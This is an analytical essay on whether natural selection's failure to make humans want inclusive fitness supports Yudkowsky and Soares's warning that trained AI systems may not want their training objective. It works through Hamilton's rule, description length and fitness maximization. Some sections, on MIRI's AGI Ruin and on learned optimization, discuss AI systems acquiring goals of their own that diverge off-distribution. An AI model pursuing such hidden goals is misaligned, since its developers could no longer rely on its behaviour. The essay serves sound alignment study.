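# Inclusive fitness as a simple objective that natural selection failed to instill

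## What is the argument about inclusive fitness, and what are its terms?

Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through its relatives, weighted by relatedness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964 to explain why animals sometimes help one another at a cost to themselves, and evolutionary biologists still use it to work out which traits natural selection favors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use it in an argument about artificial intelligence. They observe that natural selection has favored whatever spread copies of genes since before there were animals, yet the people it produced want sugar, sex and status, and few want genetic fitness itself. They conclude that training an AI system toward an objective gives little assurance that it will come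 to want that objective.

People disagree about how far the human case supports this conclusion. Some of the disagreement is about biology, and much of it is about what "simple" means when Yudkowsky calls inclusive fitness a simple objective.

### Natural selection and Hamilton's rule

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in ways that their offspring inherit, and those differences affect how many offspring survive. Variants that leave more surviving offspring become more common, without anyone having to intend it. In the simplest models, an organism's fitness is the number of its offspring that reach adulthood. Reproductive success is therefore evolution's selection criterion, which is whatever determines the variants a process keeps. In AI training, the selection criterion is usually a "loss", a number that measures how bad the system's output is. A procedure called gradient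 descent lowers the loss by adjusting the system's internal numbers in small steps.

With few exceptions, the early mathematical models of natural selection did not allow a trait to evolve if it harmed, on average, the individuals who had it. They could explain the familiar sacrifices of parental care because they counted offspring. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, saw that offspring are not genetically special, because an individual's full sibling is as likely as its child to carry a copy of a given gene of that individual's, with probability one half.

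A person has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Two full siblings inherit the same two copies with probability 1/4, share exactly one with probability 1/2, and share neither with probability 1/4. The expected fraction they share is therefore (1/4 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2. Biologists call this fraction relatedness and write it *r*. It is 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

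Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors an act that leaves the helper with *c* fewer offspring and a relative with *b* more whenever *c* < *br*, where *r* is their relatedness (notation from Wild and West 2026, *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*). Suppose an animal gives up 1 offspring so that its full sibling can raise 3 more. Then *br* is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which exceeds 1, so selection favors the help. For a half-sibling *br* would be 0.75, and for a cousin 0.375, so selection would oppose the same sacrifice.

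One can check the sibling case by counting copies of a gene that causes the helping. The offspring that the helper gives up would have carried the gene with probability one half, so the gene loses half a copy on average. Each of the sibling's three extra offspring carries it with probability one quarter, so the gene gains three quarters of a copy on average. The gain exceeds the loss, so the tendency to help spreads. Under the rule, helping breaks even when the relative gains 1/*r* offspring for each one the helper gives up. Hamilton wrote that, in the world of the model, an animal will give its life to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

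Hamilton's rule scores a single kind of act. *The inclusive fitness controversy* distinguishes the rule, a statistical result about a population, from inclusive fitness, which Hamilton defined as a causal property of one organism. To calculate inclusive fitness, one starts with the organism's own offspring, subtracts those it has because neighbors helped, adds back those it lost because neighbors harmed it, and then adds its own effects on its neighbors' offspring, each multiplied by relatedness. For example, a bird might raise four young, one of which would have died without a sister's help, and help its brother raise three more than he otherwise would. The bird's inclusive fitness is then 4 − 1 + (3 × 1/2) = 4.5. The chick that the sister saved counts toward her inclusive fitness, at a weight of one half.

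The subtraction prevents double counting. Wild and West give the example of species in which young adults delay breeding to help at a relative's nest and later receive the same kind of help. Crediting such a helper with both the help it gave and the help it received makes helping look more advantageous than it is. Specialists disagree about how much to subtract. Fromhage and Jennions have proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which puts the received costs and benefits back in, and argue that organisms appear designed to maximize this instead. Wild and West reply that the proposal misreads Hamilton's definition, which removes only what is unusual about an individual's neighbors and keeps the effects that everyone in the population experiences. Their reply seems persuasive, but the dispute was still going on in November 2026, which is a reason to be cautious about calling inclusive fitness simple.

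Hamilton was careful to say that organisms should evolve so that each one "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, also wrote that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbors' fitness according to relatedness. One of his examples is moths that have finished breeding. A camouflaged moth that lives on gives predators practice at spotting its relatives, whereas a distasteful moth with warning colors teaches predators to leave its relatives alone. The biologist A. D. Blest had found that camouflaged moths die sooner after breeding than distasteful ones, as this reasoning predicts, and that they even seem to use up their reserves in random flight. The moths behave as if they were concerned for their kin, though they probably have no idea of kin.

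### The argument as Yudkowsky and Soares state it

Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in 2007, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, from Read the Sequences. Human brains do not check whether sex will lead to children before they make it pleasurable, and people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. Selection had one criterion, and the result was a creature with many separate wants: "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." (A utility function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them.)

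Later writers most often quote the version in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI hard on an exact loss function does not create an internal representation of that function that the AI keeps pursuing when conditions change. His evidence is that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive fitness, although natural selection optimized them "on a very exact, very simple loss function". He adds that this is what happened in the only known case.

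A single case is enough to refute the idea that optimizing for something always produces a mind that wants it, but it is little evidence of how often the failure occurs. Item 16 therefore also relies on the theoretical argument that a limited search keeps the first high-scoring solutions it finds, and that these need not be minds that care about the score.

Item 21 offers a mechanism. A false belief leads to failures that correct it. A hunter who is wrong about where the deer are goes hungry, and the correction pushes toward more or less one right answer. But many goals lead to the same behavior in every situation that has come up so far. In a forest without candy, a liking for sweetness and a wish for grandchildren both lead a creature to eat ripe fruit, so no failure there distinguishes the two. On this account, human abilities carried over to conditions as strange as those of a Moon landing,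 but the attachment to inclusive fitness did not.

In item 22, Yudkowsky argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why natural selection could stumble on it and why it works on so many kinds of problems. He sees no such core for alignment, meaning an AI wanting what its makers intend, and certainly none that gradient descent would find more easily than selection could have found "want inclusive reproductive fitness". He thus uses wanting fitness as his benchmark for an easy target. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human values are more complex and more fragile than inclusive fitness, and so harder to transmit.

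Many people do want children, which is an obvious objection to the argument. *A lot of people want kids*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds that people compete much harder for places at elite universities than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, even though the banks pay donors. It also describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and protects the child from every illness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually accept it, and they infer that parents love the child, not the genome. They think an AI that cared about kindness the way people care about genes would end up pursuing some hollow substitute for kindness.

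Critics dispute the argument's premises about evolution. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* divides the argument into two premises and a conclusion: evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness, humans did not end up optimizing for it, and so an AI trained for something should not be expected to optimize for that thing either. The post calls the first premise "a verbal shorthand that's technically incorrect" and the second misleading at best.

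Yudkowsky's own descriptions of inclusive fitness are also in tension. The 2007 essay on Read the Sequences describes it as "a highly abstract concept" that no human being held explicitly before the twentieth century, while the 2022 list calls it very simple. The two descriptions can be partly reconciled, because a criterion may be simple for selection to apply and still be hard for an animal to want. Selection needs no concept of fitness, since the variants that leave more copies become more common, but an animal that wants fitness has to represent the concept somehow in its brain.

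### The small-target argument

The claim that complex values are harder to transmit depends on the small-target argument, which holds that an optimization process is unlikely to hit a goal that needs many bits to specify. A goal's description length is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it in a given language. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, so if all goals of *n* bits are equally likely, a process that settles on one of them hits a particular goal with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. That is one chance in 1,024 for 10 bits and about one in 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 bits. The argument is still used in *Against Muddling Through*, a series of posts that began as a response to reviews of the 2025 book and opens with the thesis that "good" is a smaller target than "smart". The series rightly treats the claim that goodness is harder to achieve than competence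 as a separate thesis, because a small target is hard to hit only if nothing guides the process toward it.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's position, argues that human values take a long description to specify. In its example, someone asks an AI to bring about worthwhile happiness, and the AI proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. Told that this is wrong, it proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a person in a simulated world full of imaginary friends. Each correction supplies a fact that the AI could not have derived from the earlier ones. The entry adds that most long strings have no short description, so we should expect attempts to reduce values to one principle to fail. This last argument is weaker than it looks because it applies to strings picked at random, and human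 values have a history that may have left patterns in them.

The argument also depends on the entry's claim that a nearly right goal can be far worse than the right one. If it were nearly as good, the target would be large however long its description. According to Arbital, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value, for instance because the missing 50 bytes specified that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy it. A random draw would hit an exact target of 1,000 bytes with a probability of about one in 10<sup>2408</sup>. Conversely, the entry states that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right thing were very simple to encode.

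Inclusive fitness is a test case for that converse. By Yudkowsky's account, it was a very simple target, and natural selection failed to instill it. This is surprising because selection did not draw goals at random. By the formula alone, a random draw would hit even a 20-bit goal only about once in a million tries, so a miss would be unsurprising. But a useful bit of information can rule out half of the remaining candidates, so 20 such bits would be enough to single out a 20-bit goal, and selection had an enormous number of generations in which to supply them.

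Perhaps hardly any of those bits carried information about goals. If item 21 of MIRI's list is right, selection gave plenty of feedback on behavior but almost none that could distinguish wanting fitness from liking the things that went along with it. Such feedback would fail to pick out a goal whether the goal was short or long, so Yudkowsky's own explanation of selection's failure does not depend on description length. Length could still add to the difficulty of instilling a long goal, but the failure cannot simply be counted as further evidence for the small-target argument.

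### What it would mean to instill fitness

Whether selection failed depends on what "instilled" means. In the least demanding sense, it means that organisms behave in ways that promote their inclusive fitness under ancestral conditions. Selection did well by this standard. For example, some gulls and terns learn to recognize their own young when they would otherwise risk wasting care on unrelated chicks. Hamilton cites Niko Tinbergen's observations of herring gulls, which accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, at about the age when chicks begin to wander between nests. Noddies, which are terns that nest in trees, never learn to recognize their young, while sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to do so in four days.

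A stricter sense requires an inner goal, something that the organism represents and steers toward. The gulls show no sign of having fitness as such a goal. They will brood very crude imitations of eggs if the shape and color are roughly right. They respond to a proxy, a feature that went along with fitness in past conditions. Humans can at least form the concept of inclusive fitness, but they came to it through biology, about a century ago at most, and few adopted it as an aim.

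Another question is whether organisms keep pursuing fitness off-distribution, meaning in conditions unlike those in which selection took place. Contraception is the standard example of their failure to do so. In item 15, MIRI says this failure came late. Farming did not cause it immediately, and it came with a burst of technology that was very fast by the standards of natural selection.

Having inclusive fitness as an inner goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving it off-distribution. A creature that cared only about food and its young could spread its genes in a new environment if food and young still went with reproduction there. A creature that wanted only inclusive fitness would fail at it, according to the 2007 essay on Read the Sequences, if it had no detailed knowledge of what leads to reproductive success. Under item 16, the AI must both represent the loss function internally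 and keep pursuing it in changed environments. Pursuit off-distribution matters most for the warning about AI, because developers can watch how a system behaves in training, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what it will do afterwards.

People who agree that natural selection failed, in the stricter senses, to instill inclusive fitness as a goal still draw different lessons from that failure. Yudkowsky and Soares take it as a warning that applies even more to complex values, since even a simple objective did not become the goal of the minds it shaped. Another possible lesson is that how hard an objective is to instill does not depend on how long it takes to describe, in which case the length of human values is a poor reason to expect difficulty. Fitness might also never have been simple for selection, which had to build wants out of whatever ancestral brains could represent. Or the failure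 might be specific to selection, which may lack the means AI developers have for shaping what a mind wants.

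## How short is a description of inclusive fitness?

Yudkowsky calls inclusive fitness "very simple" but does not name a language in which to measure its simplicity. The choice can matter more than anything else for a short description, though it hardly matters for a long one.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a low complexity because a one-line program prints it, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no much shorter program will reproduce it. No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every string, and nobody has an exact figure for inclusive fitness. In practice, people look for a short program and treat its length as an upper limit.

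The program has to be written in some reference language. According to the invariance theorem, changing the language changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant, provided that both languages can express every computation. Suppose that the shortest program for an object in language A is *n* bits long, and that a translator for A written in language B takes *c* bits. The translator followed by the A program is itself a program in B, so the object's complexity in B is at most *n* + *c*. The same reasoning works in the other direction. The translator does not depend on the object, so *c* is the same for every object.

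If the translators take 100,000 bits, the lengths of an object's descriptions in the two languages can differ by at most 1% for an object of ten million bits. But if an object takes 200 bits in A, the theorem guarantees only that it takes no more than 100,200 in B. One could design a language in which a single symbol stands for inclusive fitness. So if fitness is a short target, whether its description is shorter than that of another short target, such as a liking for sweetness, depends on the language. The claim that human values take longer to describe than fitness is safer, but only if values take many more bits than the translator does.

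Conditional description length is the number of additional bits needed to specify something to a learner that already has certain concepts. A few symbols will specify a chess opening to a chess player, but someone who has never seen a board must learn the rules first. An object's complexity is at most the complexity of the background concepts plus the object's conditional description length given those concepts, up to a small correction. A one-sentence definition may therefore be a short description only for people who already have the background concepts.

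### What the one-sentence definition takes for granted

To turn the one-sentence definition of inclusive fitness into something a computer could calculate, one has to make several decisions that it leaves open.

A description of inclusive fitness has to specify what counts as a copy of a gene. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) asks parents whether they would object if their children moved to silicon and left their genomes behind. In a comment, the AI researcher Alex Turner asks whether fitness has to involve genomes, or whether the same pattern of information written in binary would also count. Turner points out that the whole ancestral record fits both readings. Soares agrees that there is no fact about which one selection "wanted", but thinks this does not improve the outlook for AI.

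Relatedness depends on a reference population. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (Levin and Grafen, 2019) describes it as a measure of genetic similarity on which an individual scores 1 with itself and 0 with a randomly chosen member of the population. Two neighbors might score 0 if the population is their village and more than 0 if it is their continent, even though their genes haven't changed.

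A description of inclusive fitness also has to specify how offspring are credited. Hamilton's definition assigns them to whoever caused them, so an insect queen's larvae count toward the workers that rear them. Levin and Grafen describe a game in which each of two animals can give its partner *b* extra offspring, and both gain a further *d* if both help, as when two hunters catch more than twice as much as one. The whole bonus would vanish if either animal held back, so each could be credited with all of it, but crediting both in full counts it twice.

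One must also choose between counting an individual's offspring over a lifetime and measuring how fast its line grows. Suppose an asexual species has two types of female, and all daughters survive. Early breeders have two daughters at age one and then die, while late breeders have three at age two and then die.

| | Daughters per lifetime | Descendants alive after 2 years | Descendants alive after 6 years | Growth per year |
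|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early breeder | 2 | 4 | 64 | × 2 |
| Late breeder | 3 | 3 | 27 | × 1.73 |

Late breeders are fitter by lifetime number of offspring, but early breeders are fitter by growth rate. The ranking also depends on conditions. If only one daughter in three survives, late breeders do better on both measures, because they exactly replace themselves while the early breeders' population shrinks by a third every year.

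Smith, Doulcier and colleagues show in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* that when generations overlap, neither lifetime offspring nor growth rate determines the other. In their example, individuals give birth at a rate of 0.2 and die at a rate of 0.1. Dividing the rates gives two offspring per lifetime, and subtracting them gives a growth rate of 0.1. A type with both rates doubled would still have two offspring per lifetime, but its growth rate would be 0.2. After a disaster that kills much of the population, selection favors this faster type. The stage of life at which crowding limits numbers determines which measure better predicts whether a new type will invade.

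The best strategy can also depend on the time horizon. Smith and colleagues consider an annual plant whose seeds may either germinate at once or wait in the soil. In steady conditions, it is best for every seed to germinate at once. But a single year of total drought wipes out a line whose seeds all do this, so over a long run of good and bad years a plant does better if some of its seeds wait. Variance in offspring number matters too, even when the average is fixed. A new mutation that raises average offspring number by a small fraction *s* escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2*s* divided by that variance. If *s* is 0.02, the probability is about 4% when the variance is one and 2% when it is two. In 1976 the biologist S. C. Stearns described fitness as "Something everyone understands but that no one can define precisely", a remark Smith and colleagues quote at the start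 of their paper.

These decisions take few bits to record. Choosing among four known options takes two bits, so six such decisions would add 12 bits for a biologist who knew the options. The description becomes long when it must also explain the ideas behind them: what a gene is, what counts as an offspring or a population, and what would have happened if an animal had acted differently. A learner that lacked these ideas would need something close to a working model of biology to understand the sentence.

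### The dispute over a general definition

Biologists also disagree about whether any definition covers every case. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson published a strongly worded critique of inclusive fitness theory in August 2010, and 137 theorists signed a rebuttal the following March (Birch and Okasha 2015).

Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, question whether offspring can always be credited to the actions of particular individuals. Hamilton's procedure works only if an individual's offspring number is a sum of separate parts, each caused by one individual's action. An ant queen's offspring number can't be divided this way if her brood survives only when several kinds of worker act together. Experiments on microbes have also found that the effects of cooperation do not simply add up. Allen and colleagues conclude that inclusive fitness exists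 only for a small subset of evolutionary processes.

Many defenders answer with a version of Hamilton's rule that does not require additivity. They fit a formula to a population's genes and offspring numbers. In the formula, an individual's offspring number equals a baseline, minus *c* if it carries the gene, plus *b* if its partner does. When *b* and *c* are the best-fitting values, and *r* is the statistical association between partners' genes, selection makes the gene more common exactly when *rb* > *c*.

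Allen and colleagues object that this holds for any data and that *b* and *c* need not reflect causes. They imagine a jealous animal that attacks a partner with five offspring. The attack reduces the partner's offspring to four and leaves the attacker with none instead of one. Because the victims still have more offspring than most animals, the fitted *b* and *c* are both positive, and someone using the standard interpretation would conclude that the attackers give up offspring to help their partners.

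The philosopher Jonathan Birch concedes much of this in *The inclusive fitness controversy*. Birch compares the general rule to the statement that a candidate becomes US president if and only if they get at least 270 electoral votes, which is true but does not help forecast the result. Birch still finds the rule useful for sorting explanations. If a trait reduces its bearers' number of offspring and spreads anyway, either relatives are benefiting from it or something other than selection is spreading it. Birch accepts that inclusive fitness, as a property of one organism, depends on additivity, but argues that real populations are close to additive when selection is weak in a particular sense.

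Levin and Grafen also defend inclusive fitness as an approximation. They grant that offspring number predicts genetic change correctly in a wider range of models. But an animal's offspring number depends partly on its partners' genes, which it cannot control, so they think offspring number is a poor guide to what the animal's own behavior is for.

*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (Matthijs van Veelen, 2025), the latest attempt to settle the dispute, shows that the fitting method yields a family of rules, one for each formula a biologist might fit. For traits that affect only their bearers, the rule is 0 > *c*. Hamilton's rule adds a term for the partner's gene. A longer rule, *rb* + *r*′*b*′ > *c*, adds a bonus *b*′ that arises only when both partners carry the gene. Every rule in the family gives the correct direction of selection in every case, so correctness and generality don't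 set Hamilton's rule apart. Van Veelen argues that a rule is meaningful only if its formula matches how offspring number actually depends on behavior in the population under study.

In the longer rule, *r*′ equals *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, where *p* is the frequency of the helping gene. Suppose *r* is 1/2, *c* and *b* are both 1, and *b*′ is 0.8. The left-hand side is then 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5*p*), or 0.9 + 0.4*p*, which exceeds 1 only when *p* is greater than 1/4. Selection therefore removes the gene when it is rare and spreads it when it is common. One can still write this as *rb* > *c*, but *b* and *c* must then change as the gene spreads.

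*eLife* published the reviews of van Veelen's paper, and the reviewers disagreed. One held that Hamilton's rule is already fully general and exact, and predicted that the paper "will not change minds". Another, who read the revised version, sided with van Veelen. This reviewer replied that van Veelen had already granted in the original manuscript that the standard rule applies everywhere, and that the new generality lay in the range of formulas one can fit. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomed the framework but noted that it does not predict the outcome of selection, which the user has to supply in advance.

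Biologists seem to face a trade-off when they try to keep the description short. The version of Hamilton's rule that holds everywhere is short, but its *b* and *c* depend on whatever happens in a population, so calculating them requires the population's full record. A rule whose *b* and *c* stay fixed gets longer as the animals' interactions get more complicated. The quantity that Hamilton defined for a single organism is exact only when fitness effects are additive. Yudkowsky's phrase "very exact, very simple" doesn't fit any of these versions well.

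### Four reference languages

The easiest way to see how many bits the background takes is to compare fitness with a liking for sweetness in four settings. Each setting supplies a set of concepts, so we can ask how many more bits are needed to describe a target given those concepts, even though not all the settings are strictly programming languages.

Both targets have short descriptions in English after 1964. A biologist can define inclusive fitness in about twenty words because the term exists and readers already know about genes and relatedness. Hamilton had to introduce the idea, which took him two papers and 52 journal pages.

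Fitness has a short description in mathematical notation. The Price equation gives the change in a gene's frequency from one generation to the next in one line: *w̄*Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*). Here *w* is an individual's number of offspring, *p* is 1 if it carries the gene and 0 if not, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive when carriers have more offspring than non-carriers, and the last term is zero if offspring always match their parents.

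If two carriers have three offspring each and two non-carriers have one each, the average offspring number is 2 and the covariance is 0.5. The Price equation then gives a rise of 0.25 in the gene's frequency, from 1/2 to 3/4, which matches the six of eight offspring that carry the gene. Sweetness has no comparable formula, because one would have to describe sugar molecules and the receptors that respond to them. But the Price equation is short partly because it leaves open what counts as an individual or an offspring. It holds for any parents and offspring, and someone still has to specify what *w* and *p* refer to in living things.

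In terms of an animal's sensory inputs, though, inclusive fitness takes longer to describe than food or pain. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which examines what happens when training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. Early humans could not infer from their senses that DNA exists or how their actions affected their genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues argue that for people to have wanted what selection favored, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of the many factors that influence inclusive fitness. That model could not have been made shorter by using information from the environment. Models of food and pain can be very short because they relate directly to sensory inputs.

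The argument is persuasive about genes but probably overstates how long a description of something close to fitness would have to be. Early humans could see births and could often tell who was whose child. A wish for many surviving descendants, with some concern for nieces and nephews, would not require any model of DNA. It would still be harder to specify than hunger, since one cannot taste or feel that someone is a descendant. And if Turner is right that the ancestral record does not distinguish genomes from other ways of carrying the pattern, it is unclear whether such a wish would count as wanting fitness or only a very good proxy for it.

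For natural selection, the relevant description language was changes to DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters, so specifying a position takes about 32 bits, and specifying the new letter takes between one and two more. Every single-letter change therefore takes about the same number of bits, whatever its effect. One such change, near the gene for the enzyme lactase, lets many adults digest milk, while others do nothing. An inherited taste for sugar can grow stronger through small changes to existing receptors and nerve connections, but no ancestral genome had a part for inclusive fitness that a mutation could have strengthened. Whether genes could instead have pointed to a concept that the brain learns is a separate problem.

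Soares and Turner face the same question when they discuss small changes to human psychology. Soares considers the counterargument that no small psychological change would greatly raise a person's fitness, because evolution would already have produced any change that did. Turner answers that this depends on how one measures "small". A slight adjustment to someone's readiness to cheat, given an abstract understanding of the resources and potential mates at stake, is a small change to a mind, but it may be a very large change to a genome, or one that selection could not make directly.

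Turner makes a broader reply to Soares's claim that human values are "much more complex and fragile" than fitness and so much harder to transmit. Turner thinks complexity is probably relative to the learning process and its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the evidence equally well. Humans ended up with human values, so these must form readily in at least one architecture.

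That evidence is weaker than it sounds. One could have said the same of whatever values people had ended up with, and the human case doesn't show whether a very different learner would form human values. Turner also grants that any particular set of values will be hard to transmit in full. But the reply does show that we can't infer that a goal is an easy target for selection from its short description in English. Soares would need to show that fitness has a shorter description than human values in the terms of the process that does the shaping, which seems doubtful for natural selection.

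### A criterion that nobody has to write down

The best defense of calling fitness simple is that natural selection applies the criterion without anyone encoding it. This happens because, as Levin and Grafen observe, genes get into the next generation through offspring. A programmer who simulates evolution writes rules for copying, mutation and death, but doesn't need a line of code that calculates fitness. Once a world has such rules, the criterion requires no further bits. It works the same way for bacteria and whales, with no list of exceptions. The disputes about credit and time horizons concern how to summarize the outcome, and selection does not depend on such a summary.

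No known physical process selects for human values such as kindness or beauty just by running, as natural selection does for fitness, so anyone who wants to select for kindness has to find a way to score it, and may score it wrongly. This difference supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Natural selection never worked from a mistaken definition of inclusive fitness, so a mistaken definition cannot be why people fail to want inclusive fitness.

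However, the criterion that selection applies automatically is how many copies each variant leaves compared with others. Inclusive fitness is a way of assigning those copies to individuals. Levin and Grafen recount that Hamilton started from offspring number because selection acts through it, and that he developed inclusive fitness for its conceptual and practical advantages, although it required more assumptions. An animal that wanted inclusive fitness would have to do some version of this calculation in its head.

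The small-target argument concerns how many bits it takes to specify a goal to the mind that is supposed to acquire it. That number is no smaller when physics applies the criterion automatically. Specifying inclusive fitness to an ancestral brain would almost certainly have taken more bits than specifying hunger, and it may have taken more than specifying much of what people came to value instead.

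## Does natural selection push organisms to maximize inclusive fitness?

Whether or not inclusive fitness is simple to describe, Yudkowsky's argument assumes that natural selection was optimizing organisms for it. Biologists who study animal behavior usually assume something similar. They ask which of an animal's options would give it the highest fitness, predict that it will take that option, and are often right. Population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, mostly doubt that any general principle justifies this method.

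Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, points out that "maximization" can refer to four different claims.

| | Where selection comes to rest | Which way selection pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness of the population | A population is stable exactly when its average fitness is at a maximum | Selection raises average fitness, even if something else stops it from reaching a maximum |
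| Fitness of each individual | A population is stable exactly when every individual has the best trait available to it | Selection moves the population toward that state |

The claims about average fitness hold in simple models, where one gene affects survival, mating is random, and an animal's fitness does not depend on what others do. They can fail if any of these assumptions is false. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran published a model with two genes in which selection lowers average fitness. This can happen because offspring do not inherit their parents' gene combinations intact, so a gene that helped a parent may harm the offspring.

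### Hawks and Doves

Average fitness can also fall under frequency dependence, where an animal's fitness depends on how common its behavior is. The standard illustration is the Hawk–Dove game, associated with the biologist John Maynard Smith. Suppose animals meet in random pairs over a piece of food. An animal raises four offspring without the food, five with half of it and six with all of it. Two Doves share, and a Dove gives way to a Hawk. Two Hawks fight until one is injured. The injured Hawk raises no offspring and the winner raises six, so they average three.

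| Offspring of | when it meets a Hawk | when it meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| a Hawk | 3 | 6 |
| a Dove | 4 | 5 |

If a fraction *p* of the animals are Hawks, a Hawk averages 6 − 3*p* offspring and a Dove 5 − *p*. The first Hawk in a population of Doves averages six offspring while the Doves average five, so Hawks spread. They stop spreading when *p* is 1/2 and both types average 4.5. The population's average is 5 − 2*p*<sup>2</sup>, which falls as Hawks become more common. Selection therefore lowers the average from 5, when all the animals are Doves, to 4.5, with no contribution from mutation or chance.

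Even so, no animal in the final population could do better by switching, since a Hawk and a Dove do equally well there. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's behavior is a best response to everyone else's. So the claim about individuals still holds in a weaker form, that each animal does as well as it can given what the others do. For example, a bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbors and take their water, but once every plant has a trunk, they all spend energy on wood that could have gone into fruit.

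In one sense, selection still improves fitness at every step of the Hawk–Dove example. In 1930 the biologist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. On the modern reading, the part of the change in average fitness due to selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, divided by average fitness if generations are separate. A variance cannot be negative, so selection never lowers fitness by this measure.

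When 20% of the animals are Hawks, Hawks average 5.4 offspring and Doves 4.8, for an overall average of 4.92. Hawks then make up about 22% of the next generation. If each type kept its old number of offspring, the average would rise to 4.93, the increase Fisher's theorem gives. But more Hawks means more fights, so the average falls to 4.90.

Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that natural selection causes only the rise. Selection acts only on present differences, so on this view we should not count changes in each type's later fitness. Birch rejects this reading of the theorem because selection changes gene frequencies, which changes how much each gene helps or harms. Birch's view fits the Hawk–Dove example better, since selection is the only process at work in it. Fisher's idea is then reduced to the claim that selection favors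 whatever does better now, which doesn't imply that selection will maximize anything.

### What formal Darwinism establishes

In his "formal Darwinism" project, Grafen tries to justify treating individuals as maximizers. He connects the Price equation for gene frequencies with optimization programs, which economists use to model rational choice. An optimization program consists of a set of options and a quantity to maximize.

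Grafen proved four links between natural selection and optimization. If every individual already takes its best option, there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no available alternative would spread if it appeared. The converse of this first link also holds. If all individuals do equally badly, selection has nothing to act on yet, but some alternative would spread if it appeared. If some individuals do better than others, every gene's frequency changes by its covariance with the quantity in the optimization program. In Grafen's 2002 proof, that quantity was an individual's own expected number of offspring, relative to the average. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to animals that affect one another's fitness, where the quantity has to be inclusive fitness.

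The biologists Stuart West and Andy Gardner go further in *Adaptation and inclusive fitness* (2013). They argue that inclusive fitness is what organisms should appear designed to maximize, not just one of several accounting methods for working out which traits will spread. They say its critics have not offered an equally good alternative. They add that relatedness through common ancestry is special because it gives genes across the genome a shared interest, which allows many genes to contribute to one complex adaptation.

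If West and Gardner are right, organisms appear designed to maximize one quantity, inclusive fitness, so Yudkowsky's premise about evolution is close to the truth. But organisms can appear designed to maximize inclusive fitness without wanting it, as Hamilton's moths do.

Grafen's links depend on several assumptions, including that there is no mutation, that a parent's two copies of a gene have equal chances of reaching its offspring, and that all individuals face the same problems. The links also exclude frequency dependence, so they do not cover Hawks and Doves. Gardner and John Welch have suggested treating other animals' behavior as part of the environment that everyone shares. This would cover such cases, but the best option could then change every generation.

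Birch accepts Grafen's proofs but argues that they do not establish either of the claims about individuals. One problem is that a population in which everyone has the best trait need not be stable. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are resistant to malaria, people with two copies develop sickle-cell anemia, and people with none are vulnerable to malaria. If everyone had one copy, everyone would be as fit as possible, and selection would have no differences to act on. But if they mated at random, about a quarter of their children would have two copies and another quarter would have none. Selection would then keep both versions of the gene in the population, so every generation would include many people without the best trait. This mixed state is stable, although by Grafen's definitions selection still has something to act on.

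The philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte have examined what Grafen means by "scope for selection". A population has it if some conceivable inherited score would correlate with fitness, even if no actual gene does. Whenever individuals differ in fitness, one can invent such a score, so a population can have scope for selection even when its gene frequencies are not going to change. Okasha and Paternotte still consider the links useful as a test of what can count as an individual's fitness, and inclusive fitness passes it.

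Grafen's links also don't guarantee that a series of favored changes adds up to an improvement. In some populations, one type spreads, a second displaces it, a third displaces the second, and then the first returns, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each type spreads because it is fitter than its rivals at the time, and the links hold throughout, but the population gets no closer to an optimum.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein offers a different defense, comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. The population may stop temporarily because of its genetics, but new mutations eventually get it moving again, and its final stop is a Nash equilibrium. According to Birch, this works only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genetics are flexible enough, which theory alone can't guarantee. Birch recommends looking for the conditions under which selection does maximize fitness,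 then checking whether they held when a particular trait evolved.

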